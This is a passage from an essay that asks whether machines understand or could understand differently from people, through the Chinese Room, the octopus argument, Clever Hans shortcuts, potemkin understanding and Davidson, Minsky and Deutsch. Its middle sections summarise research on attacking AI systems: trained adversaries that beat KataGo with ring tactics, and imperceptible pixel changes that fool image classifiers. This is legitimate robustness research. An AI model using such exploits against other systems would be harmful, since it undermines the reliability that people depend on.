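Benter's type of model works differently from a handicapper, but anyone who knows racing can read its list of variables and see what each one is for. Only the proposed systems might develop concepts that people lack. None of the four gives any reason to think that a machine has grasped something about racing that people could never learn. The strongest evidence may well be private, because syndicates do not publish their methods, knowing that a betting advantage disappears once others share it. One veteran of computerised betting told Roeder that younger rivals had left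 him behind with "black-box AI modelling". If a syndicate's network has found an unfamiliar concept, outsiders cannot know. Colle also worries about this secrecy, and would like racing companies to publish their research and share their software.

All of these systems also work within terms set by people, who invented the contest and wrote the nervousness scale. The odds reflect bets by people and, increasingly, their programs. Even the network that predicts results from video would learn which features to use from the finishing order. Training will tend to make it sensitive to signs of fear if fear slows horses, but would not reward it for detecting fear that leaves a horse's speed unchanged. A network that forecasts races well might therefore miss much of what matters to the horse.

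## The view that machines predict without understanding

Many philosophers and computer scientists have accepted that machines can predict well but denied that prediction, however good, amounts to understanding what is being predicted. In their view, a network could forecast every horse race correctly and still understand nothing about horses.

The view is common among specialists. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) cites a survey that asked 480 language-technology researchers whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of those surveyed, 51% agreed that it could and 49% disagreed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided.

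### The Chinese Room

The best-known argument is in Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980). His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer no when asked whether the man ate the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so. Some admirers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

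Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. People outside pass in more Chinese symbols. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back, and he identifies them only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call the papers they pass in "stories" and "questions", and the papers he returns "answers". Even if the rules are so good that his answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, he still doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He has done everything a computer does when it runs the program, so running the program cannot be enough for understanding.

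Searle later put the argument as a short proof, which SIUE's *Searle*, a university teaching outline, summarizes. Programs are purely formal, meaning that they operate on symbols only by shape. Minds have contents, meaning that thoughts are about things, such as hamburgers. Form does not suffice for content, because the same pattern of symbols could have any number of meanings. A program therefore does not suffice for a mind.

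A common reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the man, the rule book and the scratch paper together understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply can say that there are now two systems in one head, much as one computer can run two programs, and that the man's ignorance doesn't show that the second lacks understanding. Searle thinks this is absurd. He says the English-speaking system knows that the story is about restaurants, whereas the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle".

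That last step assumes what Searle needs to prove. He accuses his opponents of insisting without argument that the system understands, but he describes the second system only as it appears to the man. *Agentic Large Language Models* makes a related objection, that the example treats a language with 1.3 billion native speakers as the model of unintelligibility. The symbols are squiggles to Searle but meaningful to the people outside, so his inability to understand them doesn't settle whether they mean anything to the system.

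The example may also mislead people about scale. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token does roughly 100 billion multiplications to produce one. A person doing one multiplication a second would need about 3,000 years. Our sense that nothing in the room understands Chinese comes from picturing a man with some papers, and it may be a poor guide to a process of that size. This weakens the intuition Searle relies on but doesn't refute him, since he can reply that manipulating symbols doesn't produce understanding at any scale.

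Another reply would put the computer in a robot with a camera and arms, so that its symbols have some connection with the world. Searle responds by imagining the man inside the robot. Some of the symbols the man receives now come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the arms, but he doesn't know this and follows the same kind of rules as before.

Searle says that brains are machines, and that Martians made of different stuff might understand too. He treats this as a question for experiment, like whether something without chlorophyll could carry out photosynthesis. But if Martians did understand, their understanding would be the same thing as human understanding, produced by other means. He also grants that understanding comes in degrees: he understands English fully, French less well and German less still. But he writes that the computer's understanding is "zero".

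### Form and meaning

Searle allowed, for the sake of argument, that rules for manipulating symbols could produce perfect answers. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, doubt that a machine could learn such rules from text alone. ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding.) They call anything observable about language its form, such as marks on a page or movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

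$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are the things people use expressions to get across. For example, the relation links "Open the window!" to a speaker's wish that a listener open a particular window. On their account, to understand an expression is to work out the intent behind it. A model trained to predict text receives only expressions, so they conclude that it cannot learn how expressions relate to intents, however much text it gets. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad made a similar point in 1990 when he argued that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

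Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that when A wrote about ropes and nails. Then a bear attacks, and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has no idea what sticks or bears are, and cannot help.

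Bender and Koller sent a similar plea to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, which produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice. Bender and Koller's supporters can say that people have written a great deal about bears, and that a machine trained on this text resembles an octopus that has tapped every cable in the world. Bender and Koller foresaw that more text would improve the imitation, but they expected it to fail eventually because people keep having new things to say about a changing world.

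Their argument is also narrower than its reputation suggests, because it covers only systems that learn by predicting text. They accept that photographs, or data in which people have marked how two sentences are related, could teach a system something about meaning. Developers now routinely train chatbots on human ratings and often on images as well. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) still describes the output of language models as shaped entirely by regularities in text, "without causal contact" with the things described. This fits the octopus but is less accurate for a model also trained on images.

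Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, offers a more abstract version. He imagines two communities in very different worlds, one of humans and one of intelligent ants. They share no concepts but happen to have the same number of them. Both communities could then, however unlikely this is, use the same words, with the same probabilities of one word following another. The probabilities a model learned would not determine whether a given word stands for a human concept or an ant one. Nissani infers that the model's words have no definite meaning.

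The argument is weakest where it moves from the possibility that a text could fit two unrelated subjects to the claim that actual text does. Every regularity in how people write about rain, bread and grief would have to match a regularity in some unrelated part of the ants' lives. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports evidence that text constrains its interpretation more tightly. Models trained separately on text and on images arrange their representations so similarly that a simple linear transformation can match words to the right visual concepts. Given a set of photographs, the octopus might likewise be able to work out which one showed a coconut. Bender and Koller could reply that it would still need the photographs, which text alone doesn't provide.

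### Understanding as part of a shared life

A third argument is that understanding consists in what people do together, so no structure inside a machine could supply it. It draws on the later work of the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, such as giving orders, joking and consoling. Fenoglio (2026) applies this to language models in *Asymmetric Communication*. He argues that to follow a rule, one must belong to a practice in which others can correct one's work and ask for reasons, so producing the right sequence of numbers is not enough to follow the rule of addition.

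A vet who says that a horse is fit to run commits herself to that claim. Others can ask what she based it on, and if she was careless she may lose clients or her licence. If a chatbot produces the same sentence, people decide whether it is correct, and whoever relies on it bears the consequences. The sentence has no effect until somebody uses it. Fenoglio thinks these conditions hold however capable the model becomes, though they are easier to forget when the model is more fluent.

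Fenoglio calls the distinction between human and artificial participants one "of kind", not of degree, and illustrates it with Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. The lion might have the vocabulary and grammar, but we don't share the way of life that would give his words their point. He thinks this applies even more strongly to language models, which have no stake in the conversation and aren't accountable for what they produce.

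The lion is an awkward example for Fenoglio's argument. A lion hunts, rests and deals with other lions, so his words would presumably mean something to him and to them, even though we would not understand them. On Fenoglio's account, a language model has no such life and therefore no understanding at all. The example would better suit someone who believes in non-human kinds of understanding.

Fenoglio also states that no behaviour could show that a machine has crossed the line, because the line concerns its standing among people, not its abilities. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that standing. An impressive demonstration therefore can't refute the view, but the view also leaves largely open whether a machine grasps how the parts of a subject fit together, which was the sense of understanding set out at the start. A hermit may work out a great deal about the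 tides, and so understand them in this sense, even though nobody can correct him.

Other readers of Wittgenstein reach different conclusions. *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026) contends that language models don't understand language, "but they *do* it", because they have captured the practices of a culture. *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) holds that the point of language is to do things with it, and recalls a short story in which bears learn to make fire. One could insist that the fire is a trick, or one could reconsider what bears can do. The disagreement is about whether "use" includes being answerable for one's words, which Wittgenstein's slogan doesn't settle.

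All these critics see a deep difference between people and machines, which is that machines lack understanding. If a language model understands nothing, the question of whether it has a different kind of understanding does not arise. Critics usually credit models with a lesser achievement at most. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cites Yildirim and Paul's term "instrumental knowledge", which covers statistical connections that support useful predictions without a grounded grasp of the concepts.

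### Clever Hans and the photographer's tag

Searle's Chinese Room argument assumes flawless answers, so a machine's mistakes neither support nor weaken it. Mistakes do matter to a more modest argument against machine understanding, that machines' good scores often come from something other than understanding the subject.

The model for this case is a horse called Clever Hans. His owner, a retired Berlin schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked him sums, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts looked for trickery in 1904 and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed the conditions and found that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Hans had been relying on slight movements that questioners made without knowing it. They leaned forward to watch the hoof and moved their heads when it reached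 the right number. Hans couldn't add, but he was better than his examiners at noticing small human movements.

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found a similar fault in a program that recognised objects in photographs. It had learned from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 images, and did well at recognising horses. The researchers used a method that divides the program's score for "horse" among a picture's pixels and displays the shares as a heatmap.

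For many horse pictures, the heatmap highlighted a tag in the lower left corner that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and these tags appeared distinctively on horses. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) explains that the pictures came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a copyright watermark. The program's evidence for a horse became much weaker when the researchers cut out the tag, and its answer changed from "car" to "horse" when they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari.

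The faulty program was of an older type, not a neural network. A neural network with similarly high scores responded to the horse and rider, and removing the tag made almost no difference to it. But the network identified some aeroplanes by the padding that software had added to the edges of pictures to make them square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky. Nobody noticed this shortcut when checking heatmaps by eye. The researchers found it only after software had sorted the heatmaps into groups, each showing a different way of reaching the answer.

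Neural networks can rely on the tag as well. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) trained one to pick out horses as unusual among ordinary pictures, and its heatmaps highlighted the watermarks, along with bars, grids and fences. Fences are a more reasonable cue than watermarks, because a person who glimpses a large animal behind a show-jumping fence would also guess that it is a horse.

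Language models can also use shortcuts in text. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which BERT, a language model from 2018, had to pick which of two statements fitted an argument, for instance whether car theft is or is not a felony. BERT did nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that words such as "not" helped give away the right answer. When they rebalanced the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing.

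### Go, definitions and orbits

These failures came from flaws in the data that careful researchers could remove. Go is a harder case, because programs learn it by self-play and their training data contains no photographers' tags. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although the opponent itself did not play Go well.

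In Go, a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it completely. One way to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, is to let it surround a small group with a ring of stones, then gradually surround the ring. KataGo fails to defend the ring until it is too late. The trick also worked against other superhuman programs, and strong human players could learn it and win without a computer's help. Beginners learn almost immediately that surrounded stones are lost, so it looks as if KataGo never grasped the rule in general. It had learned to judge the positions that arise when programs like itself play each other, and those seldom include large rings.

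However, grandmasters have blind spots too, and researchers don't usually train an opponent for months to find them. The difficulty of repairing the flaw is stronger evidence against KataGo's understanding. A human player who lost this way once would look out for rings. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to fix the flaw by training on such positions, running repeated rounds of attack and defence, and changing the network design. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all of them, mostly by finding other versions of the ring.

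Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, ask why anyone trusts an exam in the first place. A person who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. Because human misunderstandings are few and regular, a handful of questions can rule them out. The researchers call such a set of questions a keystone. Let f(x) be 1 if someone accepts the text x as a correct use of a concept and 0 if not, and let f* be the correct judgement. A keystone S is chosen so that any human who agrees with f* on S agrees with it everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding", named after the sham villages of Russian legend, if

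$$f(x) = f^*(x)\ \text{ for every } x \in S, \qquad \text{but} \qquad f \neq f^*$$

A model can pass a test on a concept yet misunderstand it in a way that no human would. For example, GPT-4o correctly explains an ABAB rhyme scheme, fails to produce one, and then correctly judges that its own lines do not rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the sonnet and the sunk cost fallacy. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined by judging whether an example fitted, writing an example, and editing one so that it did or didn't fit.

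| Task | Potemkin rate, all models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify an example | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Write an example | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

The rates for writing and editing are the share of wrong answers. For classification, the researchers doubled that share so that guessing would score 1. A classification rate of 0.55 therefore means the models got about 27% of the examples wrong, which is poor but much better than guessing.

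How much this proves depends on whether people who can define a concept can also use it. The researchers assume they can, but teachers regularly meet students who have memorised a definition and cannot apply it. Some of the classification examples were posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. Experts labelled them, but whether a post shows a psychological bias is partly a matter of judgement. The strongest finding is the incoherence, since a model that rejects its own rhymes has not simply learned a different definition of rhyme. Even so, the framework shows only that models misunderstand things in ways people don't. One can conclude that they understand nothing only by assuming that all understanding must fail in the ways human understanding does.

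Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that predicts orbits has found the law behind them. They trained it on millions of simulated planetary paths until it could predict where a planet would go next with great accuracy. Newton's law of gravitation explains such paths by a force that grows with the two masses and shrinks with the square of the distance:

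$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

The researchers gave the network a little extra training on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. If it had organised its knowledge of orbits around something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough. They then ran the network's predictions through software that searches for a simple formula to match a set of numbers. The software found a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems.

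The network resembles the tide table more than the person who knows about the moon. It predicted accurately but had no single law to apply to a new question. But Kepler also described the planets' orbits accurately without Newton's law, and few would say that he understood nothing about them. The test shows what the network relies on when it is given a new task with little data. The network could still contain a useful regularity in a form that the extra training did not bring out.

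BERT and GPT-2 are obsolete, and all seven models in the potemkin study date from early 2025 or before, so their error rates can't be taken as those of 2026 systems. The general pattern has held up better. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), Chilson and Schwitzgebel still describe AI systems as struggling to interpret everyday scenes reliably, and they expect even the most capable ones to make mistakes that few humans would. The reason for doubting exams also still applies, because a high mark on a test designed for people shows understanding only if the machine cannot pass it in some way that people can't.

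### Patterns that people cannot see

Critics also often cite adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet a classifier that was right before can confidently give a wrong answer. To make one, researchers calculate for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the score of the wrong answer, and then change every pixel slightly in that direction. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of about 150,000 numbers. If changing each number raises the wrong answer's score by only 0.0001, together the changes raise it by about 15.

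Goodfellow and colleagues, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, concluded in 2015 that such classifiers had not learned the true concepts and had built "a Potemkin village" that works only on naturally occurring data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues dispute this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They suspected that the invisible changes alter something that does help predict what a picture shows.

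They define a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number. Let y be +1 if the picture shows a cat and −1 if it does not. A feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as y. It is robust if this remains true after the worst change δ that people would not notice:

$$\text{useful: } \; \mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robust: } \; \mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

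The symbol 𝔼 means the average over many pictures. Suppose the shape of the ears typically scores 1 for a cat, and an invisible change to the picture can lower this by 0.1. The score stays positive, so the feature is robust. If some fine texture scores 0.1 and an invisible change can lower it by 0.3, its score can become negative, so the texture is useful but not robust.

To find out whether classifiers rely on such textures, the researchers took a set of small pictures in ten classes, including dogs, cats and ships. They altered each picture, in ways people could not see, so that an existing classifier would put it in another class chosen at random, and then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels made no sense, since a picture that was clearly of a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly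 labelled ones. It classified about 63% of them correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

The classifier could not have learned this from the visible dogs and ships, because they had no connection with the labels. It must have learned from the invisible changes, and what it learned carried over to real photographs. In a stricter version, every class received the label of the next class in the list. A classifier that learned from the visible shapes would then have mislabeled every dog, but the one trained on these images still labeled about 44% of real photographs correctly.

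The experiment shows that some of the patterns hold beyond one network and one set of pictures, but not that all adversarial examples depend on such patterns. In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed some that fool a classifier but from which a new one learns nothing useful.

It also doesn't show what the patterns are. In *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that they might be real properties of cats and dogs that human eyes miss, or artefacts of the way networks process pictures. Lens flare is a similar artefact in photography. The bright discs in a photograph taken towards the sun aren't objects in the scene, but someone who knows how lenses work can use them to tell where the sun was. An artefact can therefore be a good predictor without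 being a property of the thing pictured. Buckner thinks we need a theory of how networks produce artefacts before we can tell which patterns deserve scientific study.

If some of the patterns are real, calling a machine's use of them a failure to understand may just mean that people don't use them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that optical illusions reliably fool people, yet nobody takes this as proof that humans lack intelligence. Our mistakes would look ridiculous to a creature immune to these illusions.

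The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf make the general case in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (2024). They borrow the linguists' distinction between competence, which is what a system can do, and performance, which is what it does on a given occasion. A tired person may stumble over a sentence and still know the grammar. One bias is to assume that a model that fails must lack the competence, and to overlook other things that may have caused the failure. For example, a model may consistently assign a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair but do badly when asked which one is grammatical, because answering also requires the skill of commenting on language.

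The other bias appears when a model succeeds. Researchers may dismiss the success because the model used a method that people don't use, as some networks do when they add numbers. Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to check, case by case, whether such a method is general enough to count as competence. This is a fair demand, but it can also become an excuse. If researchers attribute every failure to some obstacle, no result could show that a machine lacks competence. They must be able to test that explanation, for instance by removing the obstacle and checking whether the failure disappears.

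### Telling a shortcut from an unfamiliar cue

The photographer's tag and a subtle sign of lameness could look equally strange on a heatmap. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the conditions. A sound method should give the same answer when they alter something unrelated to the subject, such as the tag, and a different answer when they alter only the subject. Pfungst ran the first kind of test when he used questioners who didn't know the answer, and Hans's tapping changed even though the arithmetic was the same.

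To tell whether a cue is a shortcut, one has to say in advance which changes should matter and which should not, and this requires some knowledge of the subject. Testing the cue on new examples from the same source is not enough, because the tag would have worked on any number of new horse pictures from the same photographers. Requiring a cue to work under all conditions is too strict, because none does. A mercury thermometer is useless once the mercury freezes, but it isn't a shortcut, since within its range it responds to temperature itself.

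The invisible patterns in the pictures of cats and dogs work on new photographs and for newly trained classifiers, so they are not an accident of one network. But they fail when someone alters a picture without changing the animal in it. That counts against treating them as signs of the animal itself, though it matters less to someone who only needs to sort unaltered photographs.

Researchers could run the same test on Colle's video network. Besides covering the colours and the plaits, they could try the network on races from another country, or on horses that had moved from a famous stable to an obscure one. If a shoulder movement still predicted a poor finish, it would be a reliable cue, even if no trainer knew of it.

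The critics would say that this is still not understanding. Searle would compare the network to the man in the robot, who receives symbols from a camera without knowing that they show horses. Fenoglio would add that the network, unlike the punters, loses nothing when it is wrong. Bender and Koller's argument concerns systems trained on text, so it does not apply directly to a network that learns from pictures and results, but they could fairly ask whether matching pictures to results amounts to grasping what a race is. The critics would say the same of Benter's model, although people chose everything that goes into it. On this view, the network would be an instrument that measures something nobody had thought to measure. Any understanding would come later, when a trainer or a vet worked out why the shoulder moved that way and what could be done about it.

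## The view that there is only one kind of understanding

Searle assumed that any Martians who understood things would understand them as we do. Others have argued for this. They accept that a machine or an alien might really understand, but deny that it could do so in a way that people could never recognise or share. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued from what it takes to translate a language, the artificial intelligence pioneer Marvin Minsky from the limited time and materials available to any mind, and the physicist David Deutsch from the power of explanation.

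### Languages that nobody could translate

A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for organising experience. Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued against the idea that two schemes could differ so much that nothing in one had a counterpart in the other. He noticed that people who claim to have found such a scheme go on to describe it. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf held that Hopi expressed a view of the world so foreign that Hopi and English could not "be calibrated", but he used English to explain what Hopi sentences meant. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that scientists from different traditions lived in different worlds, yet he described the older worlds well in modern terms.

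Davidson's case against total difference runs roughly as follows.

1. Having a conceptual scheme goes with having a language, and two languages express different schemes only if people cannot translate one into the other.
2. To have grounds for calling something a language, we must be able to credit its speakers with particular beliefs and intentions.
3. We cannot credit them with particular beliefs and intentions unless we can translate much of what they say.
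4. Therefore we could never have grounds for saying that someone had a language, and with it a scheme, that was wholly alien to ours.

Someone who says that a bridge is unsafe intentionally presents herself as believing that it is. An observer who cannot translate any of her words has no way to pick out that belief from countless others. Davidson thinks the observer therefore has little reason to treat the sounds as speech.

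Davidson considers whether a go-between would help if we could translate Saturnian, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but nobody could put Plutonian into English. He replies that we would first have to know that the Saturnians were translating, and if they told us so, we might start to wonder whether we had translated their words correctly. He dismisses the case too quickly, because we could have evidence besides what the Saturnians told us. If they kept coming back from meetings with Plutonians with instructions for medicines that worked, that would be evidence that information had passed between them.

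Davidson also asks whether a scheme could have some other distinguishing mark, such as fitting the evidence. He argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply true, so an alien scheme would have to be largely true but impossible to translate. He then appeals to the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth for a language L to yield a statement of this form for every sentence s:

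$$s \text{ is true in } L \iff p$$

Here p is a translation of s into the language we are using. For example, "Schnee ist weiss" is true in German if and only if snow is white. Davidson concludes that we do not understand truth in a language apart from translation.

Undeciphered writing makes this hard to accept. Scholars cannot read Linear A, a script of ancient Crete, but they have good reason to call it writing, and few would doubt that some tablets contain true statements about deliveries of goods. Davidson's defenders can answer that translation has failed only in part, since scholars can read the numerals and know that people made the tablets. That reply is fair, but anyone who gives it must accept that people can recognise a language from its surroundings before they can translate most of it.

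The more general objection is that a failure to translate may show the limits of the translator. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans as intelligent*, imagine aliens who are more intelligent than people but do not recognise our numbers, equations or art as the work of intelligent beings. If those aliens followed Davidson's reasoning, they would conclude that they had no grounds for crediting us with a language. They might be right about that, but we would still have one. Davidson's argument therefore limits what an observer can justifiably claim, but leaves open what exists unobserved. He might answer that a difference nobody could ever have grounds to assert is no difference at all, but that would need a separate argument.

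Hernández Iglesias, in *Esquemas y rudimentos*, argues that denying the possibility of untranslatable languages conflicts with what we know about how people learn languages and how languages evolve. For instance, a toddler's few hundred words are not enough to translate a conversation between adults about mortgages, yet the adults are speaking a language. Davidson set aside cases in which translation works in only one direction. These are the cases that matter most for machines, because a machine's concepts might include all of ours and go beyond them.

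Davidson examines partial failures of translation, where only some of a speaker's sentences can be translated into our language. His example involves ketches and yawls, which both have two masts and differ mainly in where the smaller one stands. If a ketch sails past and a friend admires the "handsome yawl", he may have misjudged the boat. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he is more likely to be using "yawl" in an unusual way. We can work this out only because we assume he shares most of our beliefs about boats, water and what is in front of him. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity, and Davidson thinks nobody can interpret a speaker without it.

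A few unfamiliar concepts are therefore intelligible against a large shared background. But Davidson argues that nothing can force us to decide whether the friend differs from us in his concepts or in his beliefs, so he finds no clear sense in which schemes differ, even in part. He also refuses to say that all speakers share a single scheme, because if we cannot make sense of many schemes, we cannot make sense of one. His argument therefore only partly supports the view that there is a single kind of understanding. He denies that we could ever recognise a second kind, but he also denies that it makes sense to count the kinds.

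### Why separate minds might find the same ideas

In *Communication with Alien Intelligence*, Minsky (1985) expected that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. He called his arguments for this "very weak".

1. Every mind has limited time, space and materials.
2. A mind that develops under such limits will try relatively simple ideas before complicated ones.
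3. For some basic purposes only one simple idea will do, and every alternative is far more complicated.
4. Therefore minds that develop separately will arrive at the same basic ideas, such as number, object, cause and goal.

Minsky's evidence for the scarcity of simple alternatives comes partly from an experiment with Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite list of rules. Minsky set out to examine every possible machine, beginning with those with the fewest rules, but the number of machines grows exponentially with the number of rules, so he did not get far. He and his student Daniel Bobrow found that the first few thousand machines did only a few kinds of thing. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, which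 was to repeatedly make a string of symbols one symbol longer.

Minsky regarded this as a fragment of counting and called the programs that do it A-machines. Programs that do something similar but not identical, which he called B-machines, would be much more complicated, so any search that starts with simple programs would find many A-machines first. He inferred that a mind growing anywhere is almost bound to discover counting.

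Arithmetic is also hard to change slightly. If we leave out the number 4, then 2 + 2 has to equal something else, such as 5. But then 5 must be even, and so must 7 and 9, and making everything consistent only gives the old numbers new names. If we instead treat 139 and 145 as the same number, 6 has to equal zero and 4 + 5 has to equal 3. Minsky considers such systems useless for keeping track of real things. Yet a 12-hour clock uses one, with 12 in place of 6, which is why five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Arithmetic therefore has at least one simple and useful variant, so it is less isolated than he suggests. But children learn to tell the time without much trouble, and people would soon understand an alien who counted that way.

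Minsky argues for the concept of an object in a different way. If a scene has 50 features, each present or absent, there are 2 to the power 50 possible combinations, or about a quadrillion. A mind that stored every scene as an undivided whole would almost never encounter the same scene twice, so it could not learn from experience. It has to pick out groups of features that tend to stay together, such as the shape, colour and smell of an apple. Minsky uses this argument against the suggestion that aliens might perceive everything at once, as a seamless flow. They could do so only with more brainpower, and evolution tends to select against that.

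The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. Minsky recounts it as an anecdote, without figures for each type of behaviour, and it covers only tiny machines. What counts as simple also depends on Turing's notation, just as Legg and Hutter's measure of complexity depends on a choice of reference machine. Neural networks are not trained by running through short lists of rules in order, so a network may not find the simplest idea first. Researchers can, however, compare separately trained networks and measure how far the results agree.

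Even if the argument works for counting, minds could still diverge later. English and ancient Roman lawyers shared the ideas of an object, a cause and a goal, but the English developed the trust, in which one person legally owns property for another's benefit, and Roman law had no exact equivalent. Minsky accepts the general point, writing that "at some point sparseness has to fail" because complicated things allow many variations. He also concedes that his reasoning may apply only to fairly early stages of mental development, when beings still worry about survival and control of their surroundings. If aliens have gone far beyond that, communication may be impossible. His argument is weakest for very advanced minds, where a difference in kind seems most likely.

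### Whether people can explain anything

Deutsch, whom Barnum (2012) credits with the idea of a universal quantum computer, makes a bolder claim in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the main passages. The astrophysicist Martin Rees had speculated that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch answers with a dilemma.

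1. If another intelligence understands something that people cannot, then either people lack speed and memory, or they lack some other ability that no machine could supply.
2. Pencil and paper, and now computers, can make up for a lack of speed and memory.
3. To suppose that people lack some other ability is to claim that the world is not explicable, which is equivalent to believing in the supernatural.
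4. Therefore people can understand whatever any intelligence can.

The claim about computers rests on the well-established result that a universal computer can perform any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A phone can play chess, forecast the weather or imitate another phone without new parts. Deutsch holds that human brains are universal in this sense too. He guesses that every true AI would be "a general-purpose explainer", as people already are. If so, a machine could have more speed and memory than a person, but not a higher level of understanding.

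Contributors to the discussion doubt that computing something amounts to understanding it. One says that with an endless notebook and endless time he could probably work out a certain value of the Ackermann function, which produces unimaginably large numbers, but that this would have little to do with understanding the result. Another says he could have learned the symbol manipulations of logic in kindergarten without knowing what they were for. Similarly, giving the man in Searle's Chinese room more paper would not teach him Chinese.

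Deutsch does not equate computing with explaining, so he deals separately with the possibility of a missing ability. The universality of computers does not rule out that possibility, so his argument against it depends on the comparison with the supernatural. The comparison fails because something that people cannot explain might still have an explanation, just as electrons are not supernatural even though no dog will ever understand them.

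Several philosophers and linguists have argued that people face limits of this sort, and *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (Vlerick and Boudry, 2017) describes their positions. Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people could in principle solve, from mysteries, which they could not. Jerry Fodor calls the human mind epistemically bounded. Colin McGinn calls a type of mind cognitively closed to a property of the world if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of that property. All of them argue that the brain evolved to solve practical problems in a particular environment, which did not require it to be capable of understanding everything.

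McGinn's examples of what he thinks lies beyond human understanding also include free will and how the brain gives rise to consciousness. He believes consciousness has a perfectly natural explanation. He suggests that people cannot find it because they understand things by breaking them into elements and working out how the elements combine, and this method does not work for consciousness.

Vlerick and Boudry reply that McGinn conflates two meanings of "understand". People can understand part of the world, in the sense of having an accurate and coherent account of it, or understand a theory, in the sense that it makes intuitive sense to them. Ptolemy's astronomy made intuitive sense to people for centuries but was false. Nobody can picture a particle that is in two places at once, but physicists can accurately describe how such particles behave with the equations of quantum mechanics. McGinn's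 evidence is mostly that philosophers feel bewildered when they think about consciousness. This shows at most that the true theory would not make intuitive sense to us, and people might still discover it.

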